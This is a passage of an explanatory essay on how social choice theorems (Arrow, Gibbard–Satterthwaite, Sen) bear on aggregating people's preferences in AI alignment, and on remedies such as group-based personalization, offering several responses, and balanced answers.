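Mishra concludes from the theorem that no unique voting rule can align a model democratically. This is right in the sense that every rule has some defect, but people can still reasonably choose one. The theorem is also less restrictive when the rule may choose at random. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a proof that the rule behind Nash learning is the only randomized rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions once they are adapted to random choice.

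The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a strategyproof rule that always picks a definite winner must either follow one person or always choose between the same two responses. Random choice helps only in a limited way, because under the version of the theorem that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, a strategyproof random rule must be a mixture of these two kinds of rule.

Drawing a participant at random is such a mixture, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses it as its main example of a strategyproof rule. If the draw picks you, you get your favorite, and otherwise your ranking has no effect, so you have no reason to lie. But one extremist among a hundred participants would determine one reply in a hundred. Both theorems apply only when there are at least three responses to choose from. With only two, a simple majority vote satisfies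 all the conditions.

Sen's theorem concerns private matters. Suppose Priya and Tom can each decide whether their own chatbot tells crude jokes. Priya most wants nobody to get the jokes, but she would rather get them herself than have Tom get them. Tom most wants Priya to get them, but he would rather get them himself than have nobody get them. If each decides for themselves, Priya declines the jokes and Tom accepts them. Yet both would have preferred that Priya get the jokes instead of Tom.

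The conflict arises only because Priya and Tom each care what the other's chatbot does. If users care only about their own chatbots, the theorem doesn't rule out letting each of them choose. Mishra takes the theorem to mean that no democratic version of RLHF can respect the private preferences of more than one person, but Mishra's own example doesn't produce a contradiction. In it, two raters rank three statements about whether a political party is fascist. One rater's favorite statement is consistent with every choice that the example protects, and the raters don't both prefer any other statement to it.

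### Giving different people different answers

Personalization can remove a conflict completely. If the developer knows which response each user prefers, the 55 can have A and the 45 can have B. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user who prefer opposite responses. Each user gets a utility of 1 from the preferred response and 0 from the other. Any fixed policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that is given each user's type can reach an average of 1.

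Users belong to several groups at once. A young Catholic woman belongs to at least three, and these groups may prefer different replies, but she can get only one. With ten yes-or-no traits, training a separate policy for every combination would take 1,024 policies, most with little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one policy that combines the user's groups. It gives every group, including overlapping ones, the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. When almost everyone in a group shares a favorite response, that group's distortion approaches 1.

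They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. With it, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. Coffee is an easy case for personalization because one person's choice of drink doesn't harm anyone else.

The method needs a list of groups before training, and it needs to know each user's groups during both training and use. A new user with no history gets a default that the developer still has to choose. The traits also have to predict what people want. If they don't, the worst-case guarantee is no better than that of a policy that treats everyone alike. This is a serious limitation because demographic labels and learned personal weights have explained little in PRISM and Community Alignment.

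Replies can also affect people other than the user. A user may be delighted with a cruel message about a neighbor, but the message could hurt the neighbor. A developer therefore has to limit what users can ask for, and the same limits apply to users who disagree about them. Personalization can also narrow what people read. Halpern and colleagues report calls to restrict it for this reason, and any restriction would also apply to everyone.

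A developer with less information about users could set a different default for each region. Suppose half of the hundred participants live in the north, where 40 prefer A and ten prefer B, and half live in the south, where 15 prefer A and 35 prefer B. A single majority default gives 55 people their favorite. Separate defaults give 75 people their favorite and leave 25 outvoted, including ten northerners who would have gotten their favorite if the whole country had chosen B. If both regions had the same 55–45 split, both would get A, just as they would under a single default.

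Conitzer and colleagues compare building separate AI systems to a group of friends splitting up to go to different restaurants. They warn that this can divide people unnecessarily and isn't always possible. A national government, for example, may need one system for all its citizens. Unlike restaurants, AI systems with different goals may also have to interact and could come into conflict.

### Letting the user choose from several responses

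If the model shows both A and B, all hundred participants see their favorite, and the developer doesn't need to know who they are. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, show how far this can go when people's preferences are more varied. They compare a model that writes $k$ responses with any rival that writes one. The $k$ responses can always include one that the user likes at least as much as the rival's, with probability

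$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

That is 50 percent for one response, 75 percent for three and 90 percent for nine. No method can guarantee more in general.

The policy that achieves this comes from a game with $k+1$ players, each of whom offers one response. A player wins if the user prefers that player's response to all the others. When everyone uses the same policy, each player wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. At equilibrium, no player could do better by switching to another response, so no rival response can beat $k$ responses from the policy more than $1/(k+1)$ of the time.

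Ordinary Nash learning doesn't benefit from extra responses in the same way. In the invented case it would write A every time, so a user who asked for ten responses would get ten copies of A. The equilibrium for two responses writes A about 52.5 percent of the time and B otherwise. This policy still draws each response independently, so about half the time both are the same, and about a quarter of users don't see their favorite. A model that chose both responses together could always show one of each, but Cai and Zheng note that the number of possible sets grows exponentially with $k$, which makes such a model harder to train.

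The guarantee depends on users reading every response. If a developer trains a policy to write nine responses and a user reads only one, the guarantee falls from 90 to 10 percent. The developer could have another model predict which response the user would like best and show only that one, but this is personalization again, and it also requires information about the user.

Someone also has to decide which responses the model may offer. With three responses, a view that fewer than a quarter of people hold isn't guaranteed a place. A choice of responses also doesn't help people who object to one of them being available. If the 45 rank A last because it insults them, offering them B doesn't stop the model from showing A to everyone else.

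### Adding a balanced answer

A reply that fairly presents both sides often reduces the conflict, as the small drop in approval for balanced replies suggests. But it is still another candidate response, and the rules give different results for it too. Suppose the 55 rank this reply, D, in the order A, D, B, C, while the 45 rank the responses B, D, C, A. D wins the Borda count with 200 points, ahead of B with 190 and A with 165. It also wins under the worst-off rule, since everyone ranks it second. Majority comparison and Nash learning still pick A, which beats D by 55 to 45, and a randomly drawn participant never picks D.

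A developer whose model always gives the balanced answer has therefore followed the Borda count and the worst-off rule rather than the majority. That may well be right for questions about abortion or gun control, where a user can read both cases and decide. But a balanced answer isn't possible when the model has to act. A model that moderates a forum must either remove a disputed post or leave it up, and one asked for a one-sided speech must either write it or decline.
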